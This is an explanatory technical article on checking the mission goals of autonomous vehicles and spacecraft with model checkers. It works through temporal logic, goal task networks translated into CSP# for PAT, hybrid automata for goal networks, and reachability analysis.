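# Checking the mission goals of autonomous systems with model checking

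## What does it mean to check a mission goal before deployment?

An autonomous system receives goals and works out its own actions. Mars rovers, underwater survey vehicles and software agents can all work this way. A mission goal is a condition that the operators want the system to bring about (photograph the wreck) or keep true throughout (stay out of the shipping lane). Such a goal can be faulty even when the software pursuing it is sound. To check goals before deployment, engineers describe the system and its surroundings in a formal model. They then run a model checker, a program that searches everything the model allows, looking for a way to achieve the goals or a way that pursuing them goes wrong.

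Spacecraft operators have mostly not checked mission goals before deployment, because they have mostly sent commands rather than goals. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference as seen at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A command sequence fixes which tasks happen and when, so engineers with a good model of the spacecraft can closely predict its state and compare the prediction with the measurements it sends back. When an onboard planner picks the activities, operators don't know in advance what they will be. A small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead the planner to choose very different activities, which may still be a correct interpretation of what the operators asked for. The Perseverance rover already has some of this freedom through a planner described in *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram,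 2025), which lets it adjust to temperature swings, battery performance and activities that fail or finish early.

Testing works much less well for an autonomous system than for a scripted one, and Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* gives several reasons. An autonomous system closes its own control loops, so testers have no convenient place to feed in a scenario. Its software must respond to any combination of events, and a test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of these. Concurrent parts of the program can also interleave differently on each run, so a scenario that passed once may fail when repeated. Pecheur's example is Remote Agent, the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft. After a year of extensive testing, it took control of NASA's Deep Space One on May 17, 1999, but the team had to stop it a few hours later because two concurrent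 threads had deadlocked under timing conditions that never came up in testing.

That fault was in the program, not in a goal, so it is evidence of how little testing covers. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, notes that the developers had run the model checker Spin on the same component before the flight and found several concurrency bugs, but the deadlock remained. Chien's survey of flown autonomy software finds that teams have relied mainly on testing and review, although testing can never prove that no bugs are left.

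Engineers check mission goals for three faults. A goal may be unreachable, meaning no sequence of actions achieves it. Goals may conflict, meaning the system can achieve each of them but not all in one mission. Or the system may be able to achieve them all, but not safely in every order. For example, a submersible that collects its rock samples first is too heavy to clear the ridge on the way home.

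None of these problems comes from the planner. Even a perfect planner will fail if its goal is unreachable, and it may use up the battery trying. Checking the planner is a related but separate task. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, a NASA paper, is about checking whether the planner's plans achieve the goals as expected and contain no action that would harm the spacecraft.

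### States, runs and a vehicle with two sites

Design-time checks work on models, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes as abstractions specific to the property in question. Each model includes only what is relevant to that property. In model checking, the model is a transition system, which is a set of states and the moves between them, with one or more states marked as initial. A state is a snapshot of everything the model records. A run is a sequence of states that the transition system allows.

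Take a vehicle that starts at base with 3 units of battery. Sites A and B are each one move from base, no route links them directly, and each move costs 1 unit. A state needs only two entries: where the vehicle is and how much charge it has left. Suppose that the vehicle keeps moving while it has charge and afterwards stays where it stopped. Then the model has exactly four runs:

- base 3 → A 2 → base 1 → A 0
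- base 3 → A 2 → base 1 → B 0
- base 3 → B 2 → base 1 → A 0
- base 3 → B 2 → base 1 → B 0

Three places and four battery levels make twelve states. A state is reachable if some run from the initial state arrives at it, and only six of the twelve are reachable. For example, the vehicle is never at base with 2 units left.

A model checker searches all runs of such a model to decide whether a stated property holds. In the simplest version that Pecheur describes, it starts from the initial states, applies the moves repeatedly, and records the states it has seen so that it does not explore them again. Suppose an engineer asks whether the vehicle can visit A. The checker examines base 3, which does not qualify, and generates the two states that can follow, A 2 and B 2. In A 2 the vehicle is at A, so the property holds, and the checker returns the run base 3 → A 2 as a witness that the engineer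 can inspect.

Now suppose the engineer asks whether the vehicle can be at A with all 3 units left. The checker examines all six reachable states and finds none that fits. The answer is therefore no for every run of the model, which no number of test drives could establish.

Anyone can do this on paper for six states. Pecheur, writing soon after the Remote Agent flight, estimated that the tools could check millions of states in hours, though the number of states grows exponentially as a model records more information. The main alternative, theorem proving, builds a logical proof and in principle has no such size limit, but it needs a skilled user to guide it. Model checking runs automatically once someone has written the model and the property, although Pecheur found that writing the model was the slow part.

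### Saying what the goal is

"The vehicle visits A" is about the simplest goal there is. Most goals say something about time and order, and engineers write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for properties of single runs. It has four main operators:

- F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true now or at some later point of the run.
- G p, "always p", holds if p is true at every point.
- X p, "next p", holds if p is true in the following state.
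- p U q, "p until q", holds if q is true at some point and p is true at every point before that.

For the two-site vehicle, each operator gives a mission sentence whose truth one can read off the four runs.

| Formula | Mission sentence | True on some run? | True on every run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F at_A | The vehicle eventually visits A. | yes | no |
| G battery ≥ 1 | The battery never runs flat. | no | no |
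| X not at_base | The vehicle's first move takes it away from base. | yes | yes |
| (not at_B) U at_A | The vehicle visits A, and stays away from B until then. | yes | no |

Three of the four runs visit A, and the run that goes to B twice does not. The answer to "can the vehicle visit A?" is therefore yes, and any of the three runs that visit A is a witness. The answer to "does the vehicle visit A whatever happens?" is no, and the remaining run, base 3 → B 2 → base 1 → B 0, is a counterexample, which is a run that shows that a property fails.

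Whether to check that some run meets the goal or that every run does depends on what determines the run. If the vehicle decides where to go, one good run is enough, because the planner can pick it. A safety rule that should hold no matter how badly the planner picks must be true on every run. The question is harder when the surroundings also affect the run, for example when a current may push the vehicle off course. Pistore and Traverso, in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains*, point out that one plan then has many possible executions, and that a designer may be able to enforce some requirements on all of them and others only on some.

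A model checker tests whether an LTL formula holds on every run. In computation tree logic (CTL), the formula itself specifies "some run" (E) or "every run" (A), and the two can be nested. *nuXmv for planning* (Magnago, 2019), a University of Trento lecture, gives an example with toy blocks in which, from every reachable state, some run leads to a state with all the blocks on the table. The corresponding property for the vehicle, "From every reachable state, some run leads back to base", is false because the vehicle can end up at location A or B with an empty battery. Checking only that the vehicle returns to base at some point after its first visit would not reveal this problem, because that property holds on all four runs.

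### Turning a checker into a planner

If an LTL checker only checks whether a property holds on every run, an engineer can obtain a witness by giving it the opposite of the goal. To find a run that reaches A, the engineer states the property that the vehicle is never at A, G (not at_A). The checker searches for a run that violates this property, finds base 3 → A 2, and reports it as a counterexample. The engineer can read the counterexample as a plan to move to A. This works because "not every run avoids A" means the same as "some run reaches A".

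Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso (1997), in *Planning via Model Checking*, used model checking to build a planning procedure that always ends, either with an optimal plan or with a report that no plan exists. Giunchiglia and Traverso (2000), in *Planning as Model Checking*, introduced the approach as a general paradigm, and later authors tend to credit this paper. Edelkamp (2011), in *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System*, traces the correspondence between planning and model checking to them and illustrates it with an elevator. A state in which the doors are open while the elevator moves is an error for a safety engineer, but it can serve as a planner's goal, and the error trail is then the plan that leads there. An unsolvable planning problem corresponds to a property that holds. Traverso (2015), in *20 Years of Planning via Model Checking*, lists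 applications in safety-critical systems, web services and the management of harbour facilities.

Puzzles show most clearly how much depends on the wording of the goal. In one of Magnago's, a ferryman has to take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river, at most one at a time, without ever leaving the sheep unattended with either of the others. Magnago gives the checker nuXmv the claim that no run stays safe until all three are across. nuXmv finds the claim false and prints a sequence of states that refutes it, and this sequence is a safe plan. The shortest safe plan takes seven crossings. If the goal is only to get all three across eventually, without the safety condition, the shortest plan takes five, but the ferryman leaves the sheep with the wolf or the cabbage at some point. The checker's output is still correct, because the plan meets the goal as written.

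Whether the plan is short depends on the tool. *Translating PDDL into CSP#*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, presents a method for converting problems from the standard planning language into input for a model checker called PAT, and notes that the shortest counterexample is also the shortest plan. The researchers tried several tools on the eight-tile sliding puzzle. On the two hardest positions, 31 moves from the solution, PAT needed about 10 seconds, while SatPlan, a prize-winning planner built to find shortest plans, needed about 440. Spin needed only about 2 seconds, but its plans were not the shortest. The checker NuSMV took 40-odd seconds when the claim was phrased as a condition on every single state, but found nothing in ten minutes when it was phrased in LTL. These results come from one puzzle on an ordinary desktop computer, so they are weak grounds for ranking the tools, but they suggest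 that a model checker can be a usable planner and that equivalent phrasings of a claim can take very different amounts of time to check.

Planners and model checkers are interchangeable in theory, but Computer Things' *Planning vs Model Checking* (2024) explains that they are engineered for different uses. Planners serve robots and game characters that will carry out the plan at once, so their makers focus on speed and on finding optimal plans. Makers of model checkers expect a person to read the result and repair something, so they focus on readable traces and on properties that span whole sequences of states. This makes model checkers suited to checking a mission goal before deployment, when a person can read the trace and fix the goal.

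### Where the name comes from

The name "goal analytics via model checking" comes from a 2017 proposal by Jin Song Dong and colleagues. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group funded the work, which was aimed at autonomous underwater vehicles. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Systems*, a later paper from the project by Bride, Dong and colleagues, describes a vehicle that stays under water for up to six months, surveys on its own, and has very little contact with the outside world. It may meet currents, fishing boats and hostile vehicles, any of which can make a goal unreachable. If a fault in the goals shows up in the third month, there may be nobody in contact to correct it.

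For that reason, the proposal also covered choosing new goals during the mission, which researchers call goal reasoning. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) presents the system that came out of the project, a framework for both planning and goal reasoning that uses PAT as its engine. Its input is a goal task network, a hierarchy of goals and the tasks that serve them. While the vehicle is under way, the software keeps comparing the current plan with an updated picture of the surroundings, and when the plan no longer fits, PAT works out a new one. If a new goal comes up, PAT can check whether it conflicts with the existing goals and select a subset that the vehicle can pursue together.

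The same tool can check whether the planning model could ever produce a plan that leads to an undesired event. Engineers can do this on shore. Pecheur had warned that verification on board, while the system is running, may face very tight limits on time and memory. Before launch, engineers have more of both and can still change the goals easily.

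## How are goals and their environment written for a model checker?

The model of the two-site vehicle fits on a few lines. A model of a real mission has to include many more places to visit, goals nested inside other goals and an energy budget, all in a language that a model checker accepts. For the underwater vehicle of the GRAVITAS project, Bride and colleagues first describe the mission as a goal task network, then use fixed rules to translate the network into CSP#, the input language of PAT.

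### Goal task networks

Planning researchers had long used hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller tasks, and hierarchical goal networks, which do the same with goals. A goal task network can hold both. Bride and colleagues define it over a finite set of variables V. A state s assigns a non-negative integer to every variable in V, and a goal task network e is a triple ⟨E, g, τ⟩:

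- E is a finite set of smaller goal task networks, the sub-tasks and sub-goals of e.
- g, the guard, is a condition that is true or false in each state.
- τ, the state transition, turns any state into a new state.

If E is empty, e is primitive. An element is enabled in state s when its guard is true there, and an enabled element can fire, which changes the state from s to τ(s). A valid execution of e is a sequence e₀, …, eₙ₋₁, e in which the first n elements come from E, each can fire in the state left by the previous one, and e fires last. A planning problem is a pair ⟨e, i⟩, where i is the initial state, and its solutions are the valid executions of e that start from i.

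The two-site vehicle makes a small example. Its variables are the place, the battery level and two markers for the sites already visited.

| Element | Guard | State transition |
|---|---|---|
| go to A | at base, battery ≥ 1 | now at A, battery down by 1, A visited |
| go to B | at base, battery ≥ 1 | now at B, battery down by 1, B visited |
| go home | at A or B, battery ≥ 1 | now at base, battery down by 1 |
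| survey both | A visited and B visited | no change |

The first three elements are primitive and together form the set E of the fourth. From base with 3 units of battery, "survey both" has exactly two valid executions. One is go to A, go home, go to B, survey both. In the other, B comes before A.

Bride and colleagues read a task's guard as the condition under which the task may start, and a goal's guard as the condition under which the goal counts as achieved. Nothing in the triple marks which reading applies. The second reading fits "survey both" well, because that goal's guard is checked only after the sub-tasks have run. The first fits primitive tasks but is misleading for a task with sub-tasks, since these also run before its guard is checked. An engineer who wants to forbid any diving before a systems check therefore has to put that condition in the guards of the primitive diving tasks,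 because the guard of the compound task above them is checked only after they have run.

### From the network to CSP#

CSP# joins two older languages. Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes supplies operators for combining processes, and the programming language C# supplies the code that updates variables. The manual page Process Analysis Toolkit's *Communicating Sequential Programs (CSP#) module* describes two ways of working with a finished model. A user can step through it in a simulator, picking one enabled action at a time, or state an assertion and have PAT search for the answer. The translation needs only a few constructs:

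- `[c] P` lets process P run only if condition c holds.
- `a{code} → P` performs event a, executes the code, and continues as P.
- `P ; Q` runs P and then Q.
- `P <> Q` runs either P or Q and leaves the choice open.
- `Skip` does nothing.

The engineer first declares the variables with their initial values, and then writes three definitions for each element e of the network:

```
trans_e() = [g] event_e{τ} → Skip
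sub_e()   = (e0() <> … <> en-1()) ; (sub_e() <> Skip)
e()       = sub_e() ; trans_e()
```

The first line is the firing rule, which changes the state according to τ if the guard holds. The second line picks one sub-element, runs it, and then either picks again or stops. The third line combines them so that e fires after its sub-elements have run. A primitive element needs only the first line.

Bride and colleagues apply the recipe to a survey by the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped vehicle whose side scanners reach about 15 metres. It starts at one position, has to scan two areas, and ends at another position where a crew recovers it. The primitive task is to move to location i. With the two coordinates of a position folded into one variable, it looks like this:

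```
goto(i) = [visited[i] == 0] go.i{at = position[i]; visited[i] = 1} → Skip
```

The guard allows each location only one visit. The task `survey(i)` is a repeated choice among the `goto` tasks for the locations in area i, and `mission()` is a repeated choice among the surveys. Both change the state only through their sub-tasks, so the designers omit the `trans` part from each. The last task, `rendezvous()`, is a `goto` to the recovery position. Strictly applying the recipe would make the whole mission a free choice among initialising, surveying and returning, in any order and any number of times. The designers know the order, so they write `main() = initialise(); mission(); rendezvous()` to keep the checker from exploring unnecessary runs.

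These definitions do not require the vehicle to finish anything. `survey(i)` may stop after a single location, and `mission()` may leave one area half done and return to it later. A separate condition, `goal`, sets that requirement. It is true when the vehicle has visited every location and is at the recovery position. The engineer then uses PAT to check whether `main() reaches goal`. If PAT searches breadth-first, it returns the shortest witness. Because `goal` is separate, an engineer can change the mission's goal without changing the description of what the vehicle can do.

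Bride and colleagues state a theorem that, for every goal task network, the CSP# process translated from it models all the valid plans. In a one-sentence proof sketch, they argue that every complete run of the process corresponds to a valid plan, but the theorem also requires the converse, that every valid plan appears as a run. The 2019 version of the paper had a weaker theorem, which stated only that each network has a corresponding CSP# model.

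The unproved direction has a gap that can make PAT miss a valid plan, though it cannot make PAT return an invalid one. The definition allows n to be zero, so an element may fire without running any sub-element first, but the second line of the recipe always runs at least one. Suppose a strong current has left the vehicle with just enough charge to go straight to the recovery position. The definition allows it to go there at once, but the process in `main()` has to visit some survey location first. If that detour empties the battery, PAT will report that no plan exists. Having `sub_e()` offer `Skip` at the start as well as after each round would fix this.

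*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) presents an automatic translation from vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous agents, into a file for either NuSMV or Storm, which checks models with probabilities. The researchers tried it on a real logistics system with three mobile robots. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a system in which language models write CSP# code from an informal description and PAT then checks the code against the requirements. The researchers built it because writing a correct model still takes an expert.

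### Energy and rewards on one scale

The model so far does not limit how far the REMUS-100 can travel. To model its battery, Bride and colleagues add a variable for each limited resource. For each task that uses the resource, they extend the guard to require that enough is left and the state transition to subtract the amount used. For `goto(i)`, this amount is the distance to location i multiplied by a constant, the energy needed per metre.

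The printed code contains an error. Its guard compares the remaining energy with the distance alone, but its state transition subtracts the distance times the constant. If travelling a metre uses 2 units of energy, a vehicle with 150 units left may set off for a location 100 metres away and arrive with minus 50. Bride and colleagues say that valid plans never use more energy than is available, but with the printed guard this is true only if a metre uses at most 1 unit. It would always be true if the guard also multiplied the distance by the constant.

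Among the plans that the battery allows, operators want a cheap one. PAT can look for the witness that maximises or minimises a single quantity, which is enough if energy is the only concern. With several resources there are several quantities to optimise, and PAT does not support that. Bride and colleagues therefore introduce one more variable, Λ, as a common currency. Each resource has a conversion function from its own units into units of Λ, and every task that consumes the resource lowers Λ accordingly. For energy the deduction is

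Λ := Λ − ⌊r · (energy consumed)^k⌋

where the operators choose r and k, and the brackets mean rounding down. The question to PAT becomes `main() reaches goal with max(Λ)`.

Operators can now rank any two combinations of leftover resources, and the authors think operators will find prices familiar from everyday life. But operators set the prices using their own judgement, and the formula can have effects they did not intend. The model deducts the cost once per move, so unless k is 1, the total depends on how the model divides a journey into moves. With r = 1 and k = 2, one move that uses 20 units costs 400, but two moves of 10 units along the same route cost 200 in total. Rounding down also makes any move free if its converted cost is below 1.

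If a mission cannot achieve everything, an all-or-nothing goal leaves the vehicle without a plan. Bride and colleagues therefore require the vehicle to visit only a critical subset C of the locations. Each visit adds a survey reward to Λ, and returning to the recovery position adds a recovery reward. PAT then searches the plans that cover C for the one with the best balance of rewards and costs.

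The recovery reward has to be far greater than all survey rewards together. Suppose there are ten optional locations worth 100 each, and the battery suffices either to visit them all or to return, but not both. If recovery is worth 800, a plan that abandons the vehicle can earn 1,000, and it scores higher than returning if its energy cost is less than 200 above that of the trip home. In general, let N be the number of locations, s the reward for each survey and h the energy cost of the trip home. Returning certainly scores higher if the recovery reward exceeds N·s + h, because it then earns more than N·s after energy costs, and the surveys could not earn more than that even if they used no energy.

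In the printed code, however, `rendezvous()` adds the recovery reward before it calls `goto`, and the relaxed goal no longer mentions the recovery position. A run can therefore spend the whole battery on surveys, collect the reward for returning, and end without returning because the guard blocks the last move. This run satisfies the goal as written, and no plan that returns can earn a higher reward if returning means giving up surveys. Adding the reward after the move would remove the loophole. The vehicle did return in the paper's simulation, so the simulated program may have differed from the printed one.

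Survey rewards can also be too small. If the reward for a visit is less than the energy the visit uses, the visit lowers Λ, and the best plan leaves it out unless it is required. Bride and colleagues therefore require the survey reward to exceed the energy used to move to the location, but this is not quite enough, because the vehicle usually has to come back as well. For example, if a side trip uses 60 units of energy each way and the reward is 100, the location satisfies their rule, but visiting it still makes the plan worse by 20. An operator who sees such a location missing from the plan could easily conclude that the vehicle cannot reach it, when the reward is just too small.

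### Goals over continuous quantities

A goal task network uses whole numbers and changes state only in discrete steps. But temperature, speed and battery charge change continuously, and many goals require keeping them within limits. *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems* (Braman, 2009), a Caltech thesis, deals with such goals. Its goals follow the Mission Data System, a control architecture from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a network of goals replaces the command sequence.

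In this architecture, a goal is a constraint on one state variable between two time points. A completion goal drives the variable to a value, such as moving a rover's position to a waypoint. A maintenance goal keeps the variable within required limits, such as an instrument's temperature between 15 and 20 °C. A goal can have several tactics, which are alternative sets of sub-goals. The choice between tactics depends on passive goals, which cause no action and only state the conditions under which a tactic applies. A speed-limit goal might have a fast tactic for when the rover's sensors are healthy and a slow one for when they are not. The control system of Caltech's entry in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, did not take the state of its sensors into account, and the vehicle swerved off the road into cement barriers after its laser sensor failed and its GPS degraded.

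To check such a network, Braman converts it into a linear hybrid automaton. This is a transition system with a finite number of modes, called locations, in which continuous quantities change at constant or constantly bounded rates until a condition triggers a move to another location. (These locations are combinations of goals and have nothing to do with places on a map.) The chapter *Automatic Conversion Method for the Safety Verification of Goal-Based Control Systems* gives the procedure:

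1. Cut the mission at its time points into groups of goals that are active over the same stretch.
2. In each group, find every set of goals that can run together. A goal always runs with its parent, and two tactics of the same parent never run at once. Each such set becomes a location.
3. Merge constraints on the same variable, so that the lower of two speed limits applies, and delete the location if the constraints contradict each other.
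4. Add the transitions: into a location when its tactics apply, out of it when its completion goals are done, and across to another location when a passive goal fails.
5. Build a separate automaton for each variable that the goals only monitor, such as the health of a sensor.

In the chapter's small example, a rover chooses between two routes, and its speed limit depends on its health. The middle stretch of the mission yields nine combinations of tactics. Four of these are self-contradictory, which leaves five locations.

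Braman proves that the paths through the resulting goals automaton correspond exactly to the executions of the goal network. The proof covers locations and transitions in turn, so it is much stronger than the sketch for CSP#. However, it assumes a simplified execution in which the switch away from a failed tactic is immediate and the time points always come in their scheduled order. In the real Mission Data System, the software reschedules the entire network when a tactic fails, and the failed tactic may keep running for several time steps during the rescheduling. An unsafe state that arises only during this delay would not appear in the automaton.

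The engineer finally specifies an unsafe set, the combinations of values that the system must never reach, and a model checker searches for a run that enters it. *Significant Goal Network Verification Examples*, another chapter of the thesis, reports two trials. The first involves a rover that follows a path using GPS, a laser sensor and an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rover's motion. This example has 12 state variables and 21 controlled goals, meaning goals that call for action. The rover must not move while the inertial unit is off and the GPS is degraded, and it must not move forward while the sun shines straight into the laser sensor.

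The conversion took less than five seconds and produced 38 locations. Combining these with the automata for the monitored variables gave over 200,000 discrete states, too many for the checker PHAVer to handle exactly. Braman removed variables until 3,726 states were left. For example, the health of the laser sensor could now change at random instead of depending on the angle of the sun. PHAVer then found that the rover could enter the unsafe set. Braman repaired the network by adding a tactic to the speed-limit goal that lets the rover move with its inertial unit off only if the GPS is in good or fair health. The repaired network passed. The exact property that PHAVer verified is uncertain, because the thesis's formula for the unsafe set counts fair GPS health as degraded, but the repair lets the rover move in that condition.

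The second trial is a proposed airborne probe for Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Signals take about 2.6 hours for the round trip, so the probe has to operate on its own. Its power must never fall below 10%. When it can't see the ground and its position is uncertain, it must never fly below the height that clears all terrain. The goal network produced 544 locations and over 2.5 million discrete states, too many for PHAVer to handle, so Braman wrote two new tools. One checks whether each goal has a tactic for every combination of conditions, and it found a combination for which the altitude goal had none. The other, InVeriant, first looks for locations where an unsafe condition is possible, then for a path that leads to them.

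InVeriant found that a probe with less than 30% power, in strong wind and weak sunlight, could drain its battery below the limit. It produced a path to that situation from a full battery and listed the goals responsible. It took about fifteen minutes to build the locations and about two minutes to search. Braman then added a tactic that lets the probe float at its highest altitude when power is below 30% and sunlight is weak, and the redesigned network passed.

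### Variables, divisions and the environment's moves

In both methods, the engineer decides which variables the model keeps. Bride and colleagues include the order of the survey areas and, in a more detailed version that takes PAT far longer, the points where the vehicle enters and leaves each area. They leave the back-and-forth path inside an area to the steering software. Leaving something out is safest when the reduced model allows everything the original did and more. When the health of Braman's laser sensor changes at random, every sequence that the sun could have caused is still possible, along with many that it could not. A rover that is safe in this reduced model is also safe in the fuller one, but a fault found in the reduced model may depend on a sequence that never occurs.

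The next decision is how finely to divide each variable. The Titan model has nine monitored variables. One has three values, six have two, the record of scientific events has four, and power has six. They combine in 3 × 2⁶ × 4 × 6 = 4,608 ways, and multiplying by 544 locations gives 2,506,752 states. If the model recorded power in whole percentage points, it would have about 42 million states. The extra detail would add little, because the goals refer only to the thresholds of 10, 30 and 50%. A sensible rule is to divide a variable where some goal or unsafe condition depends on which side of the division the value falls, and to divide it further only if modelling its changes requires finer steps.

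The engineer must also decide which events belong to the environment, and the two methods treat these events in opposite ways. PAT searches for a run that reaches the goal, so it resolves every open choice in the goal's favour. In the survey mission, the vehicle makes all of these choices. But if an engineer added an ocean current with the same operator, `calm() <> strong()`, PAT could return a plan that works only because the current stays calm. Braman's method searches for a run that enters the unsafe set, so it considers a sensor failing at the worst moment the model allows. The modeller's assumptions still limit what the model allows. To convert the Titan network for PHAVer, Braman had to assume that only one monitored variable changes per time step, so the wind never picks up in the same step as a camera fails.

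## Can the goal be reached at all?

A model checker's search for a run that reaches a goal can end in three ways. The checker can find a witness, or it can examine every reachable state and find that none satisfies the goal. Both results occurred in the two-site vehicle example. The search can also stop before either result if the checker runs out of memory or time, or reaches the engineer's limit on run length. An incomplete search doesn't prove whether the goal can be reached, because the goal might have been true in the next state.

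When a model checker finds no run that reaches the goal, it reports whether it searched every possibility or stopped early. Many planners can't make that distinction. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues, 2008) describes one such planner, Aspen, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built and which has commanded an Earth-observing satellite. Aspen uses rules of thumb to find a single good plan quickly and leaves most of the alternatives unexplored. Its search assumes that a plan exists. If it returns nothing, there may be no plan, or Aspen may have failed to find one. Engineers who test goals by running such a planner can therefore learn that a goal is reachable, but never that it is unreachable.

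### A puzzle with half its layouts out of reach

The 2017 proposal by Dong and colleagues illustrates reachability with the eight-tile sliding puzzle. Numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3 × 3 frame, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. The example has one starting layout and four goal layouts.

Counting inversions shows which targets are reachable. Two tiles form an inversion if the larger number comes first when the tiles are read row by row, skipping the gap. Sliding a tile sideways doesn't change the reading order. Sliding it up or down moves it past exactly two other tiles, so the number of inversions changes by 2 or stays the same. A layout with an even number of inversions can therefore only lead to layouts with an even number. Course material from Stanford University uses a similar argument for the fifteen-tile version.

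The starting layout has 22 inversions. Each target has its tiles in ascending order, with 0 inversions, or in descending order, with 28. All three numbers are even, so the parity rule excludes none of the targets. The note *15 puzzle* proves that on any board of at least 2 × 2 squares, the tiles can be moved from one layout to any other that the parity rule allows. All four goals are therefore reachable, and an exhaustive search will find a witness for each.

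Swapping any two tiles of a reachable target makes it unreachable. dCode's *8 puzzle solver* gives the example of a solved board with tiles 7 and 8 exchanged, which has one inversion. A model checker without a parity test has to generate every reachable layout and compare each with the target. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to arrange eight tiles and a gap. Half of them are reachable, so the checker has to go through 181,440 layouts before it can report that the goal is unreachable.

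That is a small search for a computer, but limiting its depth can make the result misleading. The hardest layouts are 31 moves from the solution, so a search that stops after 30 moves finds no plan for them, even though one exists. It gives the same result for the swapped target, for which there is no plan.

With the parity rule, deciding whether a layout can be reached takes time proportional to the number of squares, even on the 4 × 4 board, which has over ten trillion reachable layouts. But someone has to notice the rule first. In mission models, the nearest equivalent is often a resource budget. If the actions a goal requires use more of a resource than the system can ever have available, no order of actions will reach the goal.

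### A rover that cannot afford its uplink

Havelund and colleagues built a tool called Map, which translates Aspen's models into the language of the model checker Spin. They demonstrate it on a small, deliberately artificial model of a planetary rover that drills a hole, analyses the soil and uplinks the results to a spacecraft. The model contains the following rules:

- Power starts at 75 units and must stay between 10 and 100.
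- Drilling uses 10 units of power for each unit of depth, so the planned hole of depth 7 costs 70. It requires an empty data buffer and leaves the buffer full.
- Uplinking costs 30 units, and charging adds 25.
- An experiment consists either of one drilling, one uplink and one charge, in which the charge must end before the drilling does, or of a charge alone.

Map turns each activity into a separate process with two steps, a beginning and an end. In simplified form, the process for drilling looks like this:

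```
begin: wait until the buffer is free and empty, and power - 70 >= 10
       take the buffer; power = power - 70
end:   wait until the charge has ended
       release the buffer; mark it as full
```

The process for the experiment picks one of its two options and starts the activities in it. Spin then tries every order of steps that the waiting conditions allow, and any order that reaches the goal is a plan.

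The engineers first looked for a plan that ends in an uplink. As with the two-site vehicle, they claimed that no run satisfies F uplink_ended, and Spin found a run that does. But in that run the rover uplinked before it had drilled anything, because the uplink activity reserved the buffer without checking whether it held any data. They repaired the model so that uplinking requires a full buffer and leaves it empty.

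When the engineers repeated the check, Spin found no run, so the goal was now unreachable. Drilling and uplinking use 100 units of power, but the rover had only 90 to spend: the initial 75 plus 25 from charging, minus the 10 it must keep in reserve. The engineers raised the starting power to 85 and the capacity to 110, and Spin then returned an acceptable plan.

| Model | Order in which activities begin | Power after each | Outcome |
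|---|---|---|---|
| Original, start 75 | uplink | 45 | uplinks without data |
| Uplink repaired, start 75 | drill | 5 | drilling cannot begin |
| Uplink repaired, start 75 | charge, drill, uplink | 100, 30, 0 | uplink cannot begin |
| Power repaired, start 85 | drill, charge, uplink | 15, 40, 10 | uplinks the results |

The last plan ends with the rover's power exactly at the reserve, so 85 is the lowest starting power that works. The power never rises above 85 in this plan, so the larger capacity isn't necessary. It only makes another order possible, in which the rover charges to 110 before it drills.

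In the original model, the power shortage already prevented any run from both drilling and uplinking. The first check missed this because the goal required only an uplink, even one without data. If the engineers had specified drilling followed by an uplink, Spin would have reported immediately that no plan exists.

Finally, the engineers checked whether the rover could still uplink without drilling first. They used Spin to search exhaustively for a run that satisfies (not drill_ended) U uplink_ended and found none, which was the result they wanted. This result is informative only because the previous check had found a plan. Before the power repair, the same search would also have found nothing, because the rover could never uplink.

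Havelund and colleagues found it most natural to look for a single run in this way. One can also state the same requirement as a property of every run, but then it must apply only to runs that contain an uplink, because the model also allows dead ends and experiments that only charge the battery.

Map leaves out durations and clock times, so Spin checks the order of the activities but not how long they take. A plan from Spin might therefore miss a deadline. The omission affects an exhaustive "no" less, because if no order of activities reaches the goal when time is ignored, none will reach it when time counts. Other parts of the translation can make Spin find a plan that doesn't work or miss one that does. For example, Map does not translate the function that calculates the power for a given depth, so the user has to write it by hand, and a wrong number there could cause either error.

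### How much more time or power would be enough?

When the goal was unreachable, Spin's output did not identify the reserve as the cause. The engineers found it by studying the model, which is practical with four activities but much harder with a hundred. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute an explanation.

One way to explain why a goal is unreachable is to find the smallest change in the limits that would make it reachable. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, 2022) presents methods for finding such changes. It deals mainly with goals that cannot all be achieved together, but the same definitions cover a single goal that is unreachable by itself. One planning task is a relaxation of another if every plan for the original also works for the relaxed task. Giving the system more of a resource at the start relaxes the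 task, and so does opening a time window earlier or closing it later. A relaxation counts as an explanation if it removes the problem and no smaller relaxation among those considered does.

In their example, a rover can begin an upload to a relay satellite only between times 4 and 6, so it cannot upload both its first and its third sample. The opening time can move to any value from 0 to 4 and the closing time to any value from 6 to 10, which gives 25 possible windows, including the original. Two of these are explanations: the window could open three units earlier, at 1, or close one unit later, at 7. A window from 3 to 7 would also work, but it isn't an explanation because the window from 4 to 7 is already enough. Operators can then ask which of the two changes is feasible.

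The simplest way to find such explanations is to search each relaxed task from scratch. Eifler and colleagues tried two shortcuts. Goals the system can achieve under tighter limits are still achievable under looser ones, so the first shortcut records them and skips parts of the search that cannot add to them. The second saves the states that were just out of reach under the tighter limits and continues the search from there. Each method had two hours and 4 GB of memory per problem.

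| Limit relaxed | Problems | Solved from scratch | Solved by reusing achieved goals | Solved by reusing the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 160 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Time windows | 408 | 205 | 220 | 293 |

Reusing the search works well for time windows because a wider window usually adds only a few new states. More of a resource can allow many new actions and orderings, so each search has more to explore and reusing earlier work helps less. Even the better shortcut failed to solve about half of the resource problems and more than a quarter of the time-window problems.

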